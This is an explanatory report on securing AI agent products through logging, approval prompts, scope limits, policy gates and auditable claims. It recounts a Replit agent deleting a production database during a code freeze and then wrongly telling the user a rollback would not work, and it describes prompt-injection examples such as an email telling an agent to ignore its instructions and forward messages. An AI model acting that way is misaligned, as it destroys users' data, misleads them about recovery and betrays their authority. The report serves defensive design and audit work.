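# Engineering measures for AI agent products: logging, scope limits, disclosure and third-party audit

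## What an agent product is and what its developer promises

An agent product is software in which a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that many different products run on) carries out tasks by taking actions in other software. A chatbot returns text, while an agent product can also send an email, change a file or submit an expense claim. Examples include Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and Work, from the French company Mistral. OpenAI began rolling out an agent called ChatGPT Work in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026). OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT Work Champion Launch Resources* describes it as meant for multi-step work "that outgrows a conversation".

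An agent's mistakes have effects beyond the chat window, and buyers know it. Companies that sell agent products therefore promise that the agent stays within certain files, that a person approves anything risky, that the product keeps a log, and that outside experts have tested it. Customers can rarely tell from the sales page which promises are backed by solid engineering and which by little more than a default setting. Most of the relevant engineering is in the code and services around the model.

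### One task, from request to result

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. The system flags the hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. To extend Anthropic's example, suppose the policy requires an itemised invoice and the user tells the agent to email the hotel for one.

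The user's sentence goes first to the harness, the code around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. The harness sends the model this sentence along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that includes a tool call, a structured request to act. Here the call names the email tool and gives the hotel's address, a subject line and a message as its arguments. Before the mail service can send the email, the harness has to check the call against any rules the developer has written, perhaps show the user an approval prompt, and pass the call to the service with a credential it accepts. The result then goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or needs a person.

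Sources use the word "harness" slightly differently. Anthropic applies it to the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and lists tools and environment (where the agent runs and the systems it can reach) as separate components. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, uses it for all the runtime code between the model's output and external action. The wider sense is more useful for audit because that code handles both the approvals and the record.

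Control over the task is split among several parties:

| Party | In the expense task | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic, which trained the model | Training, and the release of new model versions |
| Product developer | Anthropic again; for many products, a different company | The harness: instructions, tools on offer, approval prompts, the run's record |
| Deployer | The employer, which set the agent up for its staff | Which apps and accounts the agent can use, and house rules |
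| User | The employee with the receipts | The request, individual approvals, standing permissions |
| Outside service | The expense system and the mail provider | Whether to accept a call, and a log of its own |
| Affected outsider | The hotel clerk who gets the email | Nothing in the agent's set-up |

Real products put the limits on an agent in the settings menu. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that in a company's ChatGPT workspace, workspace settings determine whether anyone can use an app, the outside provider's authorization determines which external account is connected, and another setting determines when ChatGPT asks before acting. Deployers add their own rules. California State University, Chico bars its members from using ChatGPT Work with two classes of university data, according to Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*. Unless a technical control enforces that rule,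 it works only if people follow it.

The tool call is the natural place for a technical control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses it as the unit of analysis because a program can check at that point who is asking, on whose authority, for what and under which policy. A valid credential does not by itself show that the user authorized an action. The employee's mail account can send messages to anyone, but the employee asked for one message to one hotel. The gap between what the credentials allow and what the user asked for widens when the main agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents, each of which may carry its own credentials and memory.

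The same review points out that outside services both carry out the agent's calls and supply content that flows back into the model. The hotel's reply arrives as text, next to the user's instructions, which are also text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. Anthropic gives the example of an email telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker's address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that ChatGPT Work has since replaced, describes an agent that is looking for a restaurant and reads a planted comment directing it to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to a malicious site. The attacker doesn't need an account with anyone. If the model complies, the harness runs the resulting call with the user's permissions.

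### Where companies make promises

Here, a commitment is a public or contractual statement by a developer or deployer about what its agent will or will not do. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds such claims in system documentation, answers to procurement questions and incident reports. They also appear on product pages and in terms of service, enterprise contracts and safety frameworks, which are policies describing how AI companies manage severe risks from their models. A company can rewrite a help page at any time, but a contract term generally stands until the parties change it.

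Documents from the same company can also differ in precision. OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* advertises agents that a business builds and shares among its staff, and lists their features, including "Require approval before agents take actions like sending messages or updating records." OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, written for business customers, says that approval is the default for actions that write data, but that the person who builds an agent can configure it differently. The two statements are compatible, but a buyer would learn only from the second that some agents in the company may send messages without anyone approving them first.

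Mistral makes a broader promise in *Safety and approvals*: "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." The page also describes an "Always allow" button, which authorizes a function for the rest of the session, and a similar switch for each function of each connected app. A user who presses the button has, in a sense, signed off on every later use of that function in the session. Whether this keeps the promise depends on what "signing off" means, which Mistral does not specify.

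Anthropic has narrowed a promise it made about where Claude Code can write files. In September 2025 the product's security documentation stated that it "can only write to the folder where it was started" and its subfolders, which Anthropic called "a clear security boundary". The first part of that wording was still online in June 2026. By August, Anthropic had limited the statement to Manual mode, in which the product asks before it edits files or runs most commands. The November version states more frankly that the "boundary is a permission prompt" and that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Users who want the operating system to enforce a restriction have to turn on sandboxing, which confines commands to an isolated environment. Interactive sessions in the terminal now start in auto mode by default, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

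The later wording is better, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But if the mechanism worked the same way in 2025, customers who relied on the earlier sentence had a weaker limit than it described. The August text also made users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

### Five promises and the measures behind them

Five promises recur across agent products, and each has a measure that could support it.

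| Promise | A current example | Measure that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within set limits | Claude Code's starting folder | Scope limits: technical restrictions on the tools, data, arguments, time or money an agent can use |
| A person approves risky actions | Mistral's sign-off in connected tools | Approval prompts, with a record tying each approval to the exact action |
| The product logs everything | Anthropic's promise for Claude Code cloud sessions | An audit log: a time-ordered record from which others can reconstruct events |
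| People know they are dealing with an AI | Often left to the deployer | Notices to people, and identification that websites can verify |
| Outsiders have tested the product | Anthropic's security reports and outside testers | Third-party audit: examination by an outside body against stated criteria |

Anthropic states, "All operations in cloud sessions are logged for compliance and audit purposes." This statement appears in a list about sessions on Anthropic's own servers, so it does not cover Claude Code running on a programmer's laptop.

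Unlike with the other measures, developers often make no promise about disclosure. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed public documentation for 30 agent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no documented default disclosure for 21 of them. Platforms for businesses generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are talking to software.

"Tested by outsiders" can mean very different things. Anthropic offers Claude Code customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as security. Anthropic also has outside specialists attack its systems. A buyer worried about prompt injection would learn more from the attacks, provided the results are public.

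None of these measures is a new idea. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed restricting the actions an agent can take, requiring human approval for some of them and making the agent's activity legible to users. A year later, Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to see what agents do. Companies have since built much of this into products, including sandboxes, approval gates and admin logs. Before OpenAI retired it, ChatGPT agent cryptographically signed its web requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

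Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has since published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and Zhao works from recent documents by the US standards agency NIST, the internet standards body IETF and the software security group OWASP. Those documents set out what a system should record or enable, but Zhao objects that they do not specify which records would show whether a particular promise holds. The paper proposes restating the promise as an auditable claim, with its terms and the evidence for it fixed before anyone checks.

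### Why a well-trained model is not proof

Training a model to behave helps a lot, but a developer who relied on it alone to keep all five promises would remain exposed to persistent attackers. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering work, reports results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks against agents. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, the figure was 5–6%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the increase with repeated attempts matters more than the exact figures because real attackers can also try again.

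Even a far lower rate would not show that a developer kept a promise such as "a person approves every external email." The rate measures how the agent tends to behave in tests, but the promise covers every email the agent actually sent. Zhao makes a related distinction between a configuration, which can show what an agent could do, and the record of a run, which is the only thing that shows what it did. Training is even less direct evidence of what an agent did than its configuration is.

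Some promises hardly involve the model. Logging, for example, depends on the harness. OpenAI disclosed on its help page that compliance logs for businesses using ChatGPT agent included the conversations but not individual actions, such as requests to apps. Even if the model had behaved perfectly in every session, the customer could not have shown this from those logs.

In a May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the harm a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the potential harm has grown with the agent's access. Anthropic's own developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company responds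 by putting fixed limits on files, network and execution environment instead of relying on prompts and model safeguards alone. This position carries some weight because Anthropic sells the model and has an incentive to present its training as sufficient.

Fixed limits also have a gap, because some rules depend on meaning. A program can easily check that an email goes only to one address, but it can't easily check that the email discloses no identifying information. Zhao counts rules like the second among the things that records cannot settle. Such promises still depend mostly on the judgment of the model or a human reader.

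Examining the whole product, not just the model, is most clearly justified when the product's developer did not make the model, as is usually the case. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, is typical. Its Breeze agents use only OpenAI models, and its customers build the agents by filling in templates. OpenAI cannot foresee every way those customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model.

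The model provider's test results also don't fully apply to someone else's product. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks and files constant and changes only the harness, and reports that the same task can have different results. Liu concludes that an evaluator has to test the model and harness together.

HubSpot cannot retrain the model to correct its behavior, but it can decide which tools and records an agent can reach and whether an action needs approval. Breeze requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, although agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can keep promises about these settings through its own engineering. If it promised that its agents never reveal a customer's data in a reply, that promise would depend partly on a model that another company trains and can replace.

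## Turning a promise into a claim that can be checked

An auditor with every company record still couldn't check the promise "Our agent is safe", because it doesn't specify a rule the agent could have broken, a set of actions or a period. Under the method Zhao proposes for auditing agents, a promise worded this way fails before anyone reads a record.

Many public claims by AI developers are hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The main obstacles included ambiguous wording, incomplete test protocols and lack of access to the evaluations. The sample is small and covers claims about models, but promises about agent products are probably no easier to check, because they also depend on the harness and on each customer's settings.

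### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict. Each record must be obtainable and have a named writer.

The parties have to fix all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise a company could look through its logs first, then choose a policy its agent happened to follow or a month when it happened to comply. Accountants similarly check a company's statement against criteria agreed in advance. Naming who writes the record is especially important for agents, because the record usually comes from the harness itself.

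For a claim that every action met a policy, the decision rule has three possible results:

- The claim is contradicted when the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a permission that nobody gave, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
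- In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The use of a third verdict between true and false predates AI agents. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) designed an algorithm that checks privacy rules against an incomplete log, treating each fact as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns the remaining conditions, which a person or a later log may be able to resolve.

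### The email promise, rewritten

Zhao's worked example is a firm whose document agent can read one folder of case files, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao invented the firm's records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example illustrates the method but does not show how often real agents break such promises.

Two systems besides the agent keep records. The firm's authorization server issues grants, which are records of who allowed what, for whom and until when. Every external email must pass through the firm's mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

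| Element | Entry for the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that goes outside the firm must fall within a grant naming its recipient and attachment hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
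| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log as evidence that no email is missing |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the advertised one in ways a customer might care about. It does not cover an email without an attachment, even if the agent has pasted confidential figures into the body. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient, so nobody needs to have looked at each email separately. A verdict for March does not apply to April, or to version 4 of the policy. If the auditor supported the March claim and the firm kept advertising the original sentence, the firm would be overstating the auditor's findings.

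The new claim is stricter in one respect. It counts only approvals recorded by the authorization server, so clicking "yes" in the agent's chat window isn't enough.

### The verdict under five sets of records

If the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration, they can see that the email tool accepts any recipient domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and that the set-up includes an approval step. The firm may want to restrict the allowed domains. The auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no record of sent emails.

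The records for one email, tx-19, are much better and show that it met P-7. The agent's log entry for 4 March names grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The March claim will lack support until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

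On 6 March the agent sent email tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains none. These records contradict the March claim.

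Alvarez may well have read that email and clicked "yes", but P-7 requires a grant, and the confirmation shows only that the interface registered an event under the account. According to an IETF draft on agent authorization, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A customer who had seen only the slogan might think the firm had kept its promise, while the auditor correctly reports a violation of P-7. This is a good reason to publish the rewritten claim next to the slogan.

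The agent's log entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other systems' records. The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Someone may have approved a grant that no surviving record contains, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, and the email is undecidable. If the lost hour had fallen within the period that matters for tx-23, the auditor would also have had to withdraw the finding of a contradiction there.

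In the last case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check. Its entries carry valid signatures and form a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email. The case can't be decided until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent that email.

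Only tx-23 contradicts the March claim. Without that email, the claim as a whole would be undecidable, and the firm would know that it needed to put the linking identifier on every email and make the gateway record which program sent it.

### Why support is harder than contradiction

A single email contradicted one claim, while a perfect set of records did little to support another. Zhao proves that this imbalance does not depend on the auditor's skill.

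A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. In one possible history of March, h₁, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, h₂, it sends a and b, then sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both cases.

R(h) denotes the records that a history h leaves, and V denotes the decision rule. Suppose the claim is true in h₁ and false in h₂, but R(h₁) = R(h₂). V depends only on the records, so V(R(h₁)) = V(R(h₂)). "Supported" would be wrong in h₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in h₁, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

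The gateway's log resolves the ambiguity because it contains c. If the grant log is complete and has no grant for c, the claim is false in every history that fits the records, whatever else the agent did that month. Supporting the claim requires more, since the auditor must rule out every history with a hidden violation.

An earlier paper, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), found a related imbalance in rules about the purpose for which someone uses data. It treats a log as the set of behaviors that could have produced it, and concludes that an auditor can prove a violation when nobody pursuing the permitted purpose would have behaved that way. If the behavior fits the purpose, the auditor can conclude only that the person acted as though obeying the rule.

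An operator that faces a contradiction could get a milder verdict by losing the log that shows it. Zhao asks auditors to report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, which helps, but a customer with enough bargaining power should probably also write into the contract that an undecidable verdict counts as a breach.

### What the evidence for support must include

The two-histories argument yields three conditions on the evidence. One is coverage, which means that an independent record must capture every action in scope. Suppose the agent could always have sent one more email without a grant and left the outside records unchanged. Then for every history in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records in which it is false, so no sound rule can return "supported". If all external email must pass through a gateway that records it, the agent can't send an extra email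 without changing the records. The auditor should compare the logs in both directions, because a delivery without a log entry suggests an omission, and a log entry without a delivery suggests an email that never left. The gateway would not be enough if the agent could also open a webmail site in a browser.

The evidence must also tie each approval to the action's arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the authorization server recorded only that Alvarez had approved "send an email", the record would be the same whether the approved email was to the outside lawyer or to the press address. The seven minimum audit fields in the IETF draft leave this gap, because they include the requested action but not arguments like the recipient. One approval can cover several emails. Zhao argues that a grant for a defined batch is just as checkable, and that constant prompts may encourage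 people to approve without thinking.

Showing that a log is complete takes different evidence from showing that its entries are unaltered. Signatures and hash chains can reveal changes to existing entries, but not an email that the agent never logged. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes measuring coverage as C = M/N, where N is the number of events that should have been recorded and M is the number with a validated record. In the case of the fourth email, the gateway recorded four emails (N = 4) and the agent's log has three (M = 3), so C is 0.75 if the agent did send all four. An auditor who took N from the agent's own log would get 3/3 and miss the gap. Brömme therefore requires an independent source for N, and warns that even C = 1 does not prove that nothing happened outside the expected events.

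A signed, tamper-evident log is not enough, though some vendors argue that it is, because the signature protects whatever was written, even if entries are missing or false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness modified to omit or invent entries as it ran, and its hash chain verified on all 28 false records. A legal duty to keep logs does not solve this problem either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which applies to some high-risk systems from December 2027, requires that they allow automatic logging, but it does not specify what the records must be or who or what must write them.

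Zhao applies the method to other common promises too. To check that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor needs run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of each control, including the approval step. To check a promise based on an evaluation, the auditor needs to know which version was tested and see separate results for each data source, next to a trivial baseline. For example, Zhao's own benchmark uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to test whether a method can spot those with more permissions than the task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Its scores by source ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging every configuration scored 0.601. A buyer who saw only the overall score would have little idea how the rules might perform on the buyer's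 own agents.

### What each record has to contain

An independent writer can still leave out a field needed to check a rule. This problem is central to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which sets five requirements for judging an action afterwards. The auditor must be able to reconstruct the action, see the stages around it, check it against a policy, trace who was responsible and trust that nobody has altered the record. Zhao co-wrote this earlier framework and then extended it from single actions to claims about many actions.

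Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable for an action if the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains. A company could therefore store millions of tool calls and still be unable to check a rule about recipients because its log format has no recipient field, and later analysis could not recover recipients that were not recorded anywhere.

The stages around an action also matter. In one of the framework's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or a way around the block.

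Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that would accompany an agent product and make such gaps visible before a dispute. It has six questions: which actions the system records, which stages the record covers, which policies a program can check, how far the record traces responsibility, what protects it from changes, and what happens if logs go missing. Buyers could start asking for the card now.

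Keeping better records need not slow an agent much. The framework's evidence includes tests of Aegis, a tool from the same research group that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identified the component that made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. The group evaluated its own tool on a fairly small set of attacks, so the speed result is more convincing than the perfect blocking rate.

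### How far to trust the outside writer

Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. In the example, the "independent" writers are the authorization server and the mail gateway, which other teams in the same firm run. That separation protects against a faulty agent or a careless product team. A customer who suspects the firm itself has much less reason to rely on it, because the same management could pressure all three teams.

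Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested automated checks on the form of decision records and found that a false record can pass all of them. Detecting the falsehood requires information from outside the record.

A log can also lose records when no one has tampered with it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy gate, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. The gate saved every decision to its database before answering. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and other faults, covering almost 156,000 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed a save before the data was safely on disk. With this setting, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and every hash chain still verified. An auditor who relies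 on an outside log should therefore ask how it behaves in a crash.

The same experiment shows why a log of permissions can't replace a log of effects. Even with the safer setting, the gate recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. An "allow" in such a log doesn't prove that the action took place. In the email example, the gateway's delivery record provides that evidence.

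If no single gateway records every action, an auditor may still be able to estimate how many went unrecorded. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, another holds 60, and 48 appear in both, leaving 32 only in the first and 12 only in the second. If the logs miss actions independently of each other, the estimated number missing from both is 32 × 12 / 48 = 8. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on replayed agent sessions while shutting down parts of the logging system. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs, or 269 of 300 if the runs excluded for technical faults count as failures.

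The estimate depended heavily on a different kind of evidence, in this case the final state of the system the agents had changed. With only the two activity logs, which failed together, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. Theodoro also found that the output doesn't show when the assumptions fail. An estimate like this can show that a log is probably incomplete, but it can't support a claim about every email, because it doesn't show whether the missing emails had grants.

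### Rules about meaning and the approver's mind

P-7 can be checked because it concerns recipients, hashes and grants. An email could satisfy it and still contain a paragraph that the recipient should never have seen. Zhao's method does not cover rules about meaning, such as "The agent discloses nothing confidential."

Many real policies contain rules of this kind. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could fully check only 17 of the 84 clauses on sharing information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In another 24, it could check at least 80% of the conditions. Some of the others depended on matters such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. As a workaround, their system lets the sender label each message with the type of information it contains, so that a program can check the label. A company could likewise promise that no email labelled "confidential" leaves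 the firm. A program could check that promise, but it would protect confidential information only if emails were labelled correctly.

Another option is to have an AI model judge the content. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that on attacks that mostly required understanding intent, fixed rules were right 48.1% of the time, while four AI judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Judging compliance with a company's policies seems harder. *PROBE* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human annotators on four policies that require interpreting meaning. The judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases. The human consensus agreed with none of its reports on one critical policy and with only 18% on another.

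The wording of the policy can also change an AI judge's verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a judge rated the same agent run safe three times, then unsafe after the researchers moved an exception to the front of the policy without changing its meaning. AI judges are useful for picking out emails that a person should read, but to use one in a decision rule, a company would at least have to fix the model and the exact policy text in advance and publish the judge's error rates. Even then, "supported" would mean that the judge had found no violation, which is weaker than showing that nothing confidential left the firm.

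Approvals have a similar limit. The grant for tx-19 shows that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but not that Alvarez opened the file. Brömme likewise notes that a recorded approval does not establish that the person understood the consequences. A company that advertises human approval as a safeguard usually implies that someone checked the request properly. It needs separate evidence of this, such as a test of how often its approvers catch planted errors.

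### What nobody has tested

Zhao did not test the method on a real or simulated deployment. The paper outlines a suitable experiment, which would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. It would count the auditors' correct verdicts, false contradictions and correct uses of "undecidable", and measure how long each check takes. Nian and colleagues have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system either.

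If their assumptions hold, the proofs are valid without such a test, but the method's practical value is less certain. If most claims about real products were undecidable, auditors could still tell companies which records to add, but buyers would have little information to rely on in the meantime. This is quite plausible, since Dai and colleagues found that the harness was the only writer in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined.

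## Limiting the tools, data and credentials an agent can use

A good log would show that tx-23 went to a press address without a grant, but by then the press would already have the attachment. If the mail gateway had refused every message without a matching grant, the email would never have left the firm. Scope limits like this one apply before an action takes effect, and they don't depend on the model behaving well.

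The ideas behind these limits are much older than AI agents. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an expense agent needs to read some receipts, submit one claim and email one hotel, but its connection to the employee's mailbox may also let it search years of messages. Complete mediation means checking every access when it happens, instead of trusting a program for a whole session because it logged in correctly.

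Both principles help against the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority they lack. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of this problem. The attacker has no permissions to take away, so the defence has to restrict the agent's permissions.

Models have often failed to protect such authority on their own. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models current in 2025 with real tools for cloud infrastructure, email and files, and no outside limits. Carefully written prompt injections succeeded in 84.8% of attempts on average. Newer models resist injections much better, but the Gray Swan results showed that a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds.

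### A written rule and an enforced one

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted data from the live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The agent was able to delete the data because nothing on the platform enforced the freeze.

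Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because an agent that can reach only the development copy can't delete customer data, even if it ignores or misunderstands a freeze. Rollback reduces the damage after a mistake, and a planning mode protects live code only while it is switched on.

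Many software teams rely on a text file of rules, similar to Lemkin's freeze, that coding agents read from the code repository before they start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Three coding agents, with their usual permission prompts off, worked on tasks that included a tempting but wrong option, such as a destructive shortcut. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused three of them.

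The title claims more than these data support. Because of an error in the script that ran the experiment, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at three of the four boundaries, so the study doesn't show how well the file works alone. The file may well have some effect, since in all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, while in five runs with it, the token never reached the service. The file also unintentionally lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because two of the file's rules conflicted on these tasks and the agent followed the one that required a feature nobody had asked for.

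Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested written instructions more directly. Three models were told in a prompt to require approval before any dangerous action, but they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing's main results count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. This scoring is too harsh for a product where a person answers, but it is less likely to explain the models' inconsistency. When Jing repeated each case five times, a model gave the same decision every time in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

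Instructions still help because they tell the agent what the user wants and prevent some failed attempts. But a company that promises a boundary needs a control that works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

### Four places to put a limit

A developer can restrict an agent at four points, and each leaves something open:

| What the limit covers | In the expense task | What can still go wrong |
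|---|---|---|
| Tools: which ones the agent has | No tool for deleting files | The agent misuses a tool it needs |
| Arguments: which values a tool accepts | Email goes only to the hotel | The email contains confidential text |
| Environment: which files, networks and systems its programs can reach | Commands see only the receipts folder | The agent does harm through a permitted online service |
| Credentials: what outside services let it do | The mail token can send messages but not read old ones | The agent misuses whatever the token covers |

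The environment limit is a sandbox, usually enforced by the operating system. The outside service enforces the credential limit, so that limit can hold even if the developer's harness has a bug. The four limits also depend on each other. Removing an agent's web browser achieves little if the agent can still run a command that downloads pages, so the tool limit also needs a sandbox. Separating test systems from production combines the environment and credential limits, because the agent works in a different environment and holds no credential for the live one.

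Developers can also set limits on spending, rate and time. A developer might let an agent spend €200 a day, send ten emails an hour or keep its access for thirty minutes. These caps limit the damage but don't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so a limit of one transfer would still allow a fraudulent transfer.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how these limits perform in coding agents in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model in each. Every task combined legitimate requirements with planted material that encouraged unauthorized actions. They switched one security setting on or off at a time and measured separately how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's goals it carried out.

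| Setting switched on | Change in attack success (percentage points) | Change in work completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| List of blocked commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Restricted file paths | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Permissions for connected tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |

Each setting was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the table doesn't rank the settings. Read-only mode looks weak partly because attacks on its tasks succeeded only 8.3% of the time without it. The right-hand column is more informative. Cutting off the network or blocking all changes prevents a lot of legitimate work when that work needs the same capability as the attack. Almost all the work lost under network isolation needed the network. More selective limits prevented little legitimate work and sometimes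 helped the agent complete its task, because a blocked attack could no longer spoil its output.

These results are encouraging only for customers who have the settings switched on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding harnesses. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205, and in 109 of those the user had to enable it. Users had to enable read-only mode in 30 of the 31 products that had it. In closed-source products, the evidence was insufficient or contradictory for just over half of the combinations. A buyer who reads that a product "supports" a restriction should therefore ask whether it is on by default and who can turn it off.

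### How a policy gate decides

Argument limits need a policy gate that reads each tool call before it runs. For the expense task, a short policy could look like this:

```
1. forbid  send_email    if it has an attachment
2. allow   send_email    if recipient = frontdesk@hotel.example
                         (once, within 30 minutes)
3. allow   read_file     if path is inside /receipts/june-trip
4. allow   submit_claim  if amount is at most €500
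5. ask     submit_claim  if amount is above €500
6. block   everything else
```

Suppose the model proposes an email asking the hotel for an itemised invoice. The decision takes four steps:

1. The harness sends the proposed call to the gate instead of the mail service.
2. The gate selects the rules for that tool and compares their conditions with the arguments, starting at the top. Rule 1 doesn't apply, because the email has no attachment.
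3. The first rule that fits decides. Rule 2 fits, so the gate passes the call to the mail service and uses up the single permitted email.
4. The harness returns the result to the model, which continues with the task.

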